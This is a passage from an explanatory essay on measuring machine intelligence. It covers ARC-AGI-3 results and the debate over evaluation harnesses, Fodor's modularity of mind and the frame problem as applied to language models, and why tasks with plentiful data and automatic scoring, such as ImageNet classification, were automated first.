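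OpenAI blamed the harness, the official software used to run the model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 29, 2026) explains that this software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another, called compaction, to summarise a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

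On September 3 the foundation published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. With a "provider adapter", which preserves its reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The foundation announced the results of its annual competition on December 4, along with newer scores for commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

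| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Systems in the competition have to run offline on limited hardware. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the 85% needed for its grand prize, and Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score, 91.25%.

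### Does the harness count as part of the system?

There is a strong case for counting memory between moves as part of a system's intelligence. Chollet's formal definition of an intelligent system includes a stored state and a way of updating it after feedback. Testers who delete a model's reasoning after each move delete much of that state. A person who forgot every plan as soon as they pressed a key would also play badly, and nobody would take the result as a measure of their intelligence.

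But a harness can also contain other people's solutions. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such a harness mostly measures its designers' intelligence, the same objection Chollet made to Deep Blue.

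The best rule is therefore to allow a system memory but not knowledge of the test. Chollet took this position in July, when he replied to OpenAI. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. By that rule, Astra's 99.9% is a fair measure of the system OpenAI sells. Burnell and colleagues would presumably agree, since they would test a whole system with its built-in tools.

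Constantin (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the adapter and its reasoning effort turned off, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. This shows that keeping a good record helped Astra more than extra thinking did. Constantin is also right that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. But the title overstates the harness's role. Much of the improvement must have come from the model, because Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two settings in OpenAI's experiment, even though the games were easier.

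The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models because it tests them all the same way. However, its scores partly depend on how well a model selects what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with this harness, but it might not lead if both models could keep all their reasoning.

A system can also learn by recording what it finds in files instead of changing a network's weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It does not train on the test games, yet it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. By Chollet's definition this is skill acquisition, although the score also reflects Frieder's many design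 choices for this test.

A system can achieve these results without remembering anything from one game to the next, because each game is designed to be new. A model could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still score zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of long-term memory storage.

### Was the definition met, or only the test?

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 falls well short of that, because the test consists of turn-based games on a small grid, while "any skill" includes driving, nursing and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In November, two months after Astra's near-perfect score, leading models were still miscounting mugs in pictures.

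ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency incompletely. Chollet's 2019 definition accounts for all of a system's knowledge and practice before the test, but ARC-AGI-3 starts counting only when the game begins. By then, a language model has already been trained on billions of examples or more. A company could again raise its score by training a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation made this harder, but not impossible, by making the private games unlike the public ones.

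Money is another resource that the score doesn't measure. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human testers each received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or less than $21 per game. Costs like Astra's may fall quickly, but they vary widely between systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the earlier versions, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

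ARC-AGI-2 provides the clearest evidence that a system can do fairly well on one of these tests without general intelligence. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score on the private puzzles a year earlier, yet a model this small presumably cannot do much else. Solving a puzzle may not even show that a system has fully learned the rule, so *PotARCin* (2026) proposes checking whether a model can apply the rule it inferred to closely related tasks.

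Still, Astra's result deserves more weight than people gave Deep Blue's. Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is much closer to such a task than chess is. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, invented its own shorthand for them and usually needed fewer moves than people. Chollet's definition allows for degrees, so this is good evidence of intelligence over a limited scope, which is a separate claim from Astra being AGI.

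Chollet's foundation does not make that claim, and Constantin reports that the test's creators said so when they published Astra's scores. They had written in the ARC-AGI-3 paper, months earlier, that the gap between AI and human-level AGI is "definitionally a moving target" and that each advance would require a new test. They treat every version of the test as a proxy, so AGI will have arrived only when the foundation can no longer design a test that people pass and machines fail.

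The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. This could be an important change, because ordinary people could solve the tasks in earlier versions without training, but most people rarely come up with a truly new idea. Unless ordinary people can pass ARC-AGI-4 too, a machine that fails it might still meet the foundation's definition of AGI.

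## Fodor's explanation: perception can be studied in isolation, thought cannot

Chollet suggested that AI had stayed narrow because researchers could define their goal precisely only for narrow tasks. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor had already given a reason why thinking in general might be hard to describe precisely. He argued that perception is the work of separate mental parts, which scientists can study one at a time, while thought can draw on anything a person knows and has no such parts. If he was right, this difference explains why researchers could say what a face recogniser has to do but not what a thinker has to do. Recognising a face takes a limited stock of information, while there is no limit to what a thinker might need to take into account.

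Fodor was writing about human psychology. His argument yields a prediction about machines only if engineers must understand an ability before they can build it. That assumption seemed safe in 1983 because most AI programs consisted of rules that people had worked out and written.

### Why the lines still look unequal

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, which make it look longer. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both lines with a ruler and found them equal.

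Fodor argued that the visual system has no access to what the viewer learned from the ruler. He called this informational encapsulation. A system is encapsulated if, while working, it can use only its inputs and its own stored information, not anything else the person knows.

*Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares perception with a blink. People blink when a friend jabs a finger towards their eyes, however sure they are that the friend would never hurt them. Perception is much more sophisticated than a blink because it involves inference. The image in the eye could come from many different scenes, and the visual system has to work out which one is there. Inferences need premises, so perception must use some background information, but persistent illusions suggest that it can use only part of what the person knows. Fodor thought this limit helped animals survive, because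 "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

He called an encapsulated system of this kind a module, and compared it to "a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists eight other marks of a module. It handles one kind of subject matter, runs automatically, and takes half a second or less. People are not conscious of its intermediate steps, and its results are fairly simple ("dog", but not "proton"). It occupies particular brain tissue, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a regular schedule in childhood. A module needs most of these marks but not all, and encapsulation is the most important.

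Fodor's examples included systems for seeing colour, analysing shapes, recognising faces and voices, and working out the grammar of a sentence. Carruthers writes in *Moderately massive modularity* that Fodor also included various systems that control movement. Fodor therefore separates perception and movement from thought, as the claim about AI does.

### Why thought is not a module

Fodor used the name "central systems" for the parts of the mind that form beliefs and make plans. His argument that they are not modules goes as follows:

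1. Central systems form beliefs.
2. Forming beliefs is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system cannot do anything isotropic or Quinean.
4. So an encapsulated system cannot form beliefs.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So central systems are not modules.

"Isotropic" means that any belief may bear on any other. Suppose Maria wonders whether her neighbour is away. A pile of newspapers on the doorstep is obvious evidence, but the dates of the school holidays or a remark last month about a sick aunt could also be relevant. Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. Fodor took his own example from science: "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy".

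A set of beliefs is "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, if the support for each belief depends on the whole set. Suppose Maria's milk has disappeared from the fridge. A burglar or a thirsty flatmate would explain this equally well. No single fact rules out the burglar, but he would have had to get through a locked door, ignore a laptop and want milk, so Maria would have to change many other beliefs to accept that theory. The flatmate theory is better because it keeps her beliefs as a whole simpler.

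A module could do neither of these things. If it had information only about newspapers and doorsteps, it could not use the remark about the aunt or judge which of two complete pictures of the world was simpler.

### The First Law

Fodor concluded that the more global a mental process is, meaning the more of a person's beliefs it can depend on, "the less anybody understands it". He called this the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science".

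His reason was that science works by isolating things, so nature must have "joints to carve it at", meaning parts that behave on their own much as they do in place. A psychologist can study how people judge the length of lines in a laboratory, because their jobs, politics and neighbours make little difference to the result. An experiment on how people decide whether a neighbour is away can't isolate the process in this way, because each participant draws on a lifetime of different knowledge. Fodor also expected central systems to have no distinct regions in the brain, because information in them flows in every direction.

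McCarthy had noticed the same difficulty in 1971. AI researchers could name many tasks they did not know how to program, but they could not yet divide intelligent behaviour into "a comprehensive set of subprocesses that can be studied separately". But McCarthy was more hopeful than Fodor. He blamed bad methods and thought the mechanisms of conscious thought would be easy to observe once people knew what to look for. His unsolved tasks also included some in perception, so perception did not yet seem to be the easier problem.

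Fodor gives a good reason to expect narrow tasks to be easier to automate than general ones, but much less reason to expect a face recogniser before a chess program. He used chess as an example of thought, since a player's move depends on whether they want to win and on what they believe about their opponent. But the rules of chess limit what can matter to the best move. A program that always tries to win can ignore everything except the game, so chess is an encapsulated task even though its human players are not encapsulated.

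### The frame problem

Programmers faced a more practical form of the same difficulty. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which arises when a program uses logic to predict the results of an action. Suppose a household robot has 1,000 facts about a kitchen and can perform 50 actions, each of which changes only a few of those facts. The robot cannot infer from logic alone that opening the fridge leaves the walls the same colour. Its programmers would have to add almost 50,000 statements, each specifying that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged.

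The answer to this version is roughly to have the program treat a fact as still true unless some action is known to change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

Philosophers, starting with Daniel Dennett in 1978, saw a wider problem behind it. If the robot moves a full teapot to a high shelf, it should infer that the lid will move too, that tea may spill, and that a short visitor will no longer be able to reach the pot. It should ignore the colour of the walls. Because of isotropy, the programmer can't rule out any belief as irrelevant in advance. But checking every belief would take the robot far too long, and skipping the irrelevant ones seems to require already knowing which they are.

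AI researchers of the time tried to limit the search by giving programs ready-made knowledge of typical situations. A "script" for a restaurant, for instance, might list ordering, eating and paying, but it would not help a program respond to something the script left out, such as a fire alarm. Fodor dismissed these methods, along with expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules), as "jumped-up habits" that missed what was most puzzling about thought.

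In 2000 Fodor went further and argued that thought could not be computation of the ordinary kind. News that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. A computer responds only to the form of a symbol, and the symbol for "no wind tomorrow" has the same form in both plans, so he concluded that ordinary computation could not explain the difference. In *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, Ludwig and Schneider (2008) reply that the argument fails by Fodor's own definitions. Something with fixed features can have different effects in different settings, just as a key opens one door and not another. They distinguish this argument from the problem of finding what is relevant, which is more serious for anyone building a machine.

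### Do beliefs change what people see?

Fodor's account of perception has critics too. If beliefs can alter what people see and hear, perception is not encapsulated, and the contrast with thought weakens.

Some of the best evidence that perception is not fully isolated comes from speech. When the first sound of a word is missing, listeners often hear it anyway. In one experiment they heard "wheel" in "The *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "The *eel is on the orange". A speech module could contain a list of English words, but choosing between these two seems to require knowing that axles go with wheels and oranges have peel. The senses also influence each other. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, an effect no single module could plausibly produce.

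Other experiments seem to show that beliefs and effort affect vision. People report traces of colour in grey pictures of objects that have a typical colour, and people who have been throwing a heavy ball at a target judge it to be farther away than people who threw a light one. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl replied in 2016 that most such results concern judgement, memory or attention rather than seeing. The heavy-ball effect, for example, disappeared when other researchers told people to report only how far away the target looked, so people may have called the target distant because it was hard to hit.

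The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert are almost immune to it. This suggests that childhood experience shapes the visual system, but it does not show that an adult can make the illusion go away by learning a fact.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case against encapsulated vision is weaker than its supporters claim. The speech results are harder to explain away, so encapsulation is probably a matter of degree. Fodor's point about science can still hold, because a psychologist needs a perceptual system to behave in the laboratory roughly as it does elsewhere, and a small influence from the viewer's beliefs would not prevent this.

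### Modules for thought

Other critics accept that perception is modular but argue that thought is too. On this view, known as massive modularity, the mind has specialised systems for reasoning about such things as physical objects, other people's minds and social exchanges. Many of its supporters are evolutionary psychologists, who think natural selection favoured a separate solution to each problem.

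Peter Carruthers defends a version of this view with a looser definition of a module. He lets a module use some outside information, as long as it cannot use all of it, whereas Fodor's modules can use none. Carruthers also has to explain how the modules' results are combined, since people can easily have a thought that involves physics, friendship and money at once. He proposes that language combines them, because a single sentence can bring together concepts from any of the modules.

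His main argument is that a mind that computes must finish its computations while the answers are still useful. A system able to draw on every belief would, he argues, have too much to search, so the mind must consist of systems with limited access to its beliefs.

Richard Samuels found the gap in this argument, which is that a system can have access to all of its information without searching all of it. A reader in a library with a million books may take any of them off the shelf, but does not have to read them all to answer a question. A quick answer requires a limited search, and limiting access is only one way to limit the search. In 2023 Tyler Brooke-Wilson argued, more broadly, that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fast processing.

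*g* is also evidence against a completely separate module for each subject, since people who reason well on one subject tend to reason well on others. Supporters of massive modularity can answer that modules may share parts, which is close to Thomson's explanation of *g*. But such modules are very different from Fodor's. Carruthers can say that thought has modules because he defines the word differently, but this doesn't refute Fodor's claim that thought is unencapsulated.

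### Is everyday thinking like science?

Fodor's argument depends most on the premise that forming beliefs is isotropic and Quinean, which he supported mainly by comparing everyday thinking with science. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, objects that Fodor hardly consulted research on how people actually reason. Even if an ideal thinker would weigh every belief for overall simplicity, it does not follow that people do.

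*So How Does the Mind Work?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2005 reply to Fodor, develops this objection with an example of how far apart connected beliefs can be. A definition of art may depend on whether all cultures have art, which may depend on how old art is, which depends on radiocarbon dating of cave paintings. A discovery about radioactive decay could therefore change somebody's definition of art. But it took thousands of scientists, working over many years and correcting each other, to make connections like these. One person deciding something in a few seconds does much less of this, and less reliably.

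Fodor had anticipated the objection that people might get by with rules of thumb, such as taking a knowledgeable friend's advice on whether to invest in potatoes. He answered that deciding whether to trust the friend is just as global a question. Pinker replies that people don't settle that question reliably either. During the dot-com bubble, many invested because everyone else was investing or because a stranger on the phone sounded confident.

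This reply leaves a theory of thought with less to explain, but the theory must still explain how Maria can think of the sick aunt when she sees the newspapers, an ability no program of 2005 could match across the range of everyday subjects. Pinker offered two ideas about how she might do it. The first is that people sort their knowledge into domains, such as physical objects, living things and other minds, each with its own guiding assumptions. To predict what her neighbour will do, Maria would consider the neighbour's opinions and wants, and ignore what she knows about rocks. The second is a network in which each unit stands for a possible belief, strengthens the units consistent with it and weakens those that contradict it. After many such local adjustments, the network settles into a state that is consistent overall, without any part of it processing the whole. Pinker admitted that these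 models might fail in the long run, but argued that Fodor had not shown that they must.

Murphy (2019), in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*, reviews 35 years of research and concludes that "massive advances" on topics such as decision making and analogy have falsified Fodor's prediction. Murphy grants that central processes may be "messier" than perception, but thinks Fodor never gave a clear argument that this makes them impossible to study. This criticism is fair against the strong version of the First Law, which says that a science of thought is hopeless. The comparative version, which says that people understand global processes less well than local ones, could still be true, and Murphy comes close to conceding it by granting that central processes may be messier.

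### What language models add

Fodor died in November 2017 (Rey 2018), a few years before language models could discuss almost any subject. He had called neural networks of the kind popular in psychology "simply hopeless" as models of the mind. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". They argued that a neural network would either fail to connect abilities in this way or do so only by imitating an old-fashioned system of symbols and rules.

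Language models have made both his dilemma and his pessimism easier to test. A current model can explain each step by which a change in radiocarbon dating could affect the definition of art. This example proves little, since the training text may have included Pinker's article or something like it. Millière and Buckner (2026) warn more generally in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model may give a right answer for the wrong reason, so performance on a task is only fallible evidence of competence.

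New tasks are better evidence, but many of them are too self-contained. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, which were unfamiliar to it. However, everything that matters in one of those games is on the grid or in the record of earlier moves, so the games are more like chess than like Maria's question about her neighbour. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are closer to Maria's question, because a freelance brief leaves out much of what the client would find acceptable. Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3% of them. Machines can therefore now do a fair amount of what Fodor thought nobody knew how to make a computer do, though they still fail often.

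Part of the method is understood. Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism called attention, which is central to nearly all language models. For each word, the network calculates how relevant every other word in the text is, and mixes in information from those words in that proportion. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the word "it" should take most of its information from "class". The network repeats this process in each layer. Attention checks every word in the text, but it uses simple arithmetic that computers can perform in parallel. This makes the search manageable for a text of ordinary length, though it seemed impossibly long to a philosopher who imagined considering beliefs one at a time.

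Language models count against the argument that a fast system must have limited access to information, since they can use botany and astronomy in the same answer and reply in seconds. They also count against Fodor's suggestion that no known kind of computation could handle relevance. But they support his description of thought as unencapsulated, because the most general machines so far are those in which almost any piece of knowledge can affect almost any answer.

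One could resist these conclusions by denying that language models have beliefs. Fodor's argument was about forming beliefs, so a system without any would not be a counterexample. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, split the question of belief into two parts, whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. The answer matters less for explaining AI's progress than it does in philosophy, because a machine that reliably finds the relevant facts has overcome the engineer's version of the frame problem, whether or not it believes them.

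Nicholas Shea, a philosopher who has written a book about concepts, points to a different gap between models and people. Brains Blog's *Distinctively Human* explains his theory that a concept is both a label that people can combine freely with other labels and a means of accessing specialised information. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit in a lift can use the concept of a sofa to recall its shape and then rotate it in imagination. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea notes that language models lack many of the special-purpose systems that people use for such simulations, and do not seem to have a map of space. If that is right, language models have the wide-ranging part of the mind that Fodor thought science could not explain, but lack some of the modules that he thought it could. This would fit their trouble with counting mugs.

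### Building a system without understanding it

None of this means that anyone has explained general thought. Kelly makes this point in *Beyond Pattern Matching* using three questions that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished about any system that processes information: what task it performs, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. For a language model, the task in training is to predict the next piece of text, and the physical parts are computer chips multiplying large tables of numbers. People know both in detail, but they know far less about the procedure, which came from training rather than from a programmer.

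In attention, for example, engineers designed the mechanism that weighs relevance, but training set the weights. Engineers can see that a model weighted a fact heavily in an answer without being able to explain why it weighted that fact more than thousands of others.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by finding it, removing it and seeing what changes. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, models became worse at choosing between "is" and "are". This shows that the models had been using it. Other researchers have traced the connections that handle agreement between nouns and verbs. These successes fit the comparative version of the First Law rather well, because grammar was one of Fodor's own examples of a module and is among the first abilities that researchers have explained in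 a language model.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Fodor's claim that thought does not divide into separate parts. Han and colleagues gave six language models 46 kinds of task in four areas: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. They paired each problem with a slightly reworded one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then compared the network's activity on the two problems to estimate how much each artificial neuron contributed to the answer, and picked out the most important 0.1% for each task.

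| | Tasks in the same area | Tasks in different areas |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between the most important neurons | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Average fall in accuracy after disrupting one task's neurons | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Disrupting the neurons for a language task barely affected reasoning. The models made grammatical mistakes but still mostly reached the right conclusions. Disrupting the neurons for physical reasoning made them write fluent sentences with wrong conclusions. GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but no clear division between the three kinds of reasoning.

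Han and colleagues suggest that these divisions, which nobody designed, arise because different computations would interfere with each other if they shared the same neurons. The divisions also match ones that neuroscientists have found in the human brain. Fodor expected central systems to have no such structure, so he seems to have been wrong on this point.

But these parts are specialised without being encapsulated. The experiment shows that different neurons contribute most in different areas, but it doesn't show that physical reasoning is cut off from what the model knows about people. The tasks were also short, and each belonged mainly to one area. Han and colleagues mention the harder case of a detective story, where predicting the next word may require combining logic, a sense of people's motives and the path of a bullet through a window. Fodor asked how a mind combines such things,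 and knowing where each one happens only begins to answer that.

Fodor's pessimism about understanding thought may therefore remain justified even if machines that think can be built. When engineers had to work out a procedure before they could program it, building a skill depended on understanding it. Training on data lets them skip that step, so machines no longer have to acquire skills in the order that people come to understand them.

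## Why tasks with data and a score were solved first

If training lets engineers build skills that nobody understands, the order in which machines acquired skills should depend on what training requires. Training works best when the task has a fixed form, examples are plentiful, and a program can score each answer. A fixed form means that the machine always receives the same kind of input and gives the same kind of output. Automatic scoring helps because a network needs millions of small corrections, more than people could supply by hand.

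On this explanation, face recognition came before general reasoning because only face recognition met these conditions. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay about predicting AI progress, contrasts chess with legal argument. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get "immediate and accurate feedback" on which are good. The essay suggests that this lack of automatic checks may be what limits machine reasoning.

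### How one photograph changes a network

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes one of the best-known networks of the 2010s, which gave each photograph a probability for each of 1,000 labels. Training it on 1.3 million labelled photographs meant adjusting 60 million weights. The arithmetic is the same with three labels and invented numbers.

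Suppose the network receives a photograph of a mug, and its last layer produces a score of 1 for "mug", 2 for "bowl" and 0 for "hat". To turn these scores into probabilities, the network raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives 24.5% for mug, 66.5% for bowl and 9% for hat, so the network wrongly labels the mug a bowl.

The error, called the loss, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss would be 0 if *p* were 100% and 0.69 if *p* were 50%. Here it is −ln(0.245), or 1.41. A computer can calculate the loss from just the label and the network's output, so it can do this for a million photographs without help.

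Now suppose that one unit in the previous layer responds to handles, and that its output for this photograph is 1. Three weights connect it to the three scores. The correction to each weight is

change = step size × (target − probability) × unit's output

The target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

| | Mug | Bowl | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
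| Score before | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability before | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Change in weight | +0.076 | −0.067 | −0.009 |
| Score after | 1.076 | 1.933 | −0.009 |
| Probability after | 27.1% | 63.8% | 9.1% |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 1.31. The network still scores "bowl" highest, but one photograph should change the network only slightly, since the next object with a handle might be a jug. The procedure also adjusts the earlier layers, including the weights that made the unit respond to handles.

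### From hand-written rules to a million photographs

Early researchers tried to write down what objects look like. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned for summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build "a significant part of a visual system". By the end of July, their programs were to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August they would move on to cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups. The programs would divide a picture into regions, describe each region's shape, and name the object by comparing the description with a stored list. For example, they would describe the side of a cylinder as two parallel straight edges joined by two parallel curves, one bulging outwards and the other inwards. The plan did not involve learning from examples.

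Five years later, McCarthy reported that programs could describe objects with flat faces, at least in principle. But nobody had a satisfactory way to describe a plant or a head of hair. Describing every hair would be unreasonable, and nobody knew what kind of approximation to use instead.

Other researchers had treated vision as sorting pictures into classes, such as the letters of the alphabet, and some of their programs learned from examples. McCarthy wrote that "classification is the wrong problem". A robot that has to find suitable parts on a table and assemble them needs to know which objects are there and how each is put together. Assigning the whole scene to one of a fixed number of categories does not give it that information.

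McCarthy was right about the robot, but classification turned out to be an excellent problem for training because a label can be marked right or wrong, whereas a description of a scene can be good or bad in many ways. A fixed list of labels also limits what can matter to the answer, much as encapsulation does in Fodor's account of perception.

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, supplied both the examples and the score. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from the internet and paid online workers to check what each one showed. Each photograph had one correct label out of 1,000 but might show several objects. Programs could therefore give five answers, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

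| Year | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |

The big drop in 2012 came from the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, which reached an error rate of 15.3% when they trained it on extra pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later, the vast majority of teams used networks of the same type.

Data and a score cannot be the whole explanation, because the contest had offered much the same kind of both for two years before the breakthrough. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s. They lacked enough computing power until they began using graphics chips.

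Speech recognition also fits the three conditions. The input is a recording, the output is a string of words, and people can create examples by transcribing speech. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the kitchen light on" and the program writes "turn the chicken light", one of the five words is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 40%. Researchers trained statistical models on transcribed speech for decades, and neural networks then set new records in the early 2010s. But a program can transcribe a joke perfectly without recognising it as a joke. Hearing also involves more than transcription. The auditory processing category in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues includes rhythm and musical judgement, and GPT-5 earned only six of its ten points.

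### Did machines see better than people?

Early in 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by a Microsoft team, reported an error rate of 4.94% on the ImageNet task, compared with 5.1% for humans. The human figure came from one person, who had practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. Machines seemed to have overtaken people, but only by 0.16 percentage points, which amounts to two or three photographs in that sample.

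A second person, who had practised on only 100 photographs, had an error rate of 12%. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, almost half of those errors occurred because the person did not realise the correct label was an option. The list included 120 breeds of dog, so the comparison partly measured how well people had learned the list. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general. Machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects that people recognise easily.

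A more serious problem was that the networks did worse on new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. When only each network's first answer counted, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The best network dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress.

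The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older ones did, and the networks' ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had gradually tuned their networks to the old test photographs, which should have made the newest networks lose the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, and that the networks could not handle even this small change.

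*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains how the new photographs accidentally became harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by measuring how many online workers agreed that a photograph showed the object. With only about ten workers per photograph, some doubtful photographs scored well by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which look two-headed but are still fair. After asking 40 workers about each photograph and correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to photographs for which several labels are correct.

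The networks were therefore less fragile than they first appeared, but people handled the change better. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people on the full list of labels. All five did equally well on both sets of photographs, while every network did worse on the new one.

The labels were also less reliable than the scores implied. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers usually use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs needed more than one label. The original label usually came from the search query that had found the photograph, even if something else in it was more prominent. With the new labels, the accuracy of networks trained in the usual way rose by at most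 1.2 points, while language models that accept images gained 5 to 6 points. Some of the language models' correct answers had been counted as wrong under the old labels. Networks trained on ImageNet may have gained less because they had learned the patterns in its labels, including the errors.

### Seeing without a list of labels

McCarthy's robot would need to answer many different questions about a scene. Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, includes questions of this kind, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

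Kelly and colleagues began with popular social media posts about AI failing at simple tasks, then wrote new questions that each tested a single skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a leading model's failure had to look absurd. Four people tried each original question using only pen and paper, and it stayed in the exam only if at least three got it right. These people typically took a minute on the remaining vision questions. Each question also has three variants that change details but require the same skill. The final exam has 136 of these four-question sets, or 544 questions, of which 316 include a picture.

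A test built from questions that models get wrong tends to include questions with wrong answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test of difficult images, have wrong labels. Kelly and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by auditing the exam, and removed 115 of the 251 remaining sets because of ambiguity or other faults. When they later asked an AI model to check the answers marked wrong, it judged only 3% of them possibly right.

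The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all sixteen tries at a set right:

| Model | All sets | Mathematics and following procedures | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
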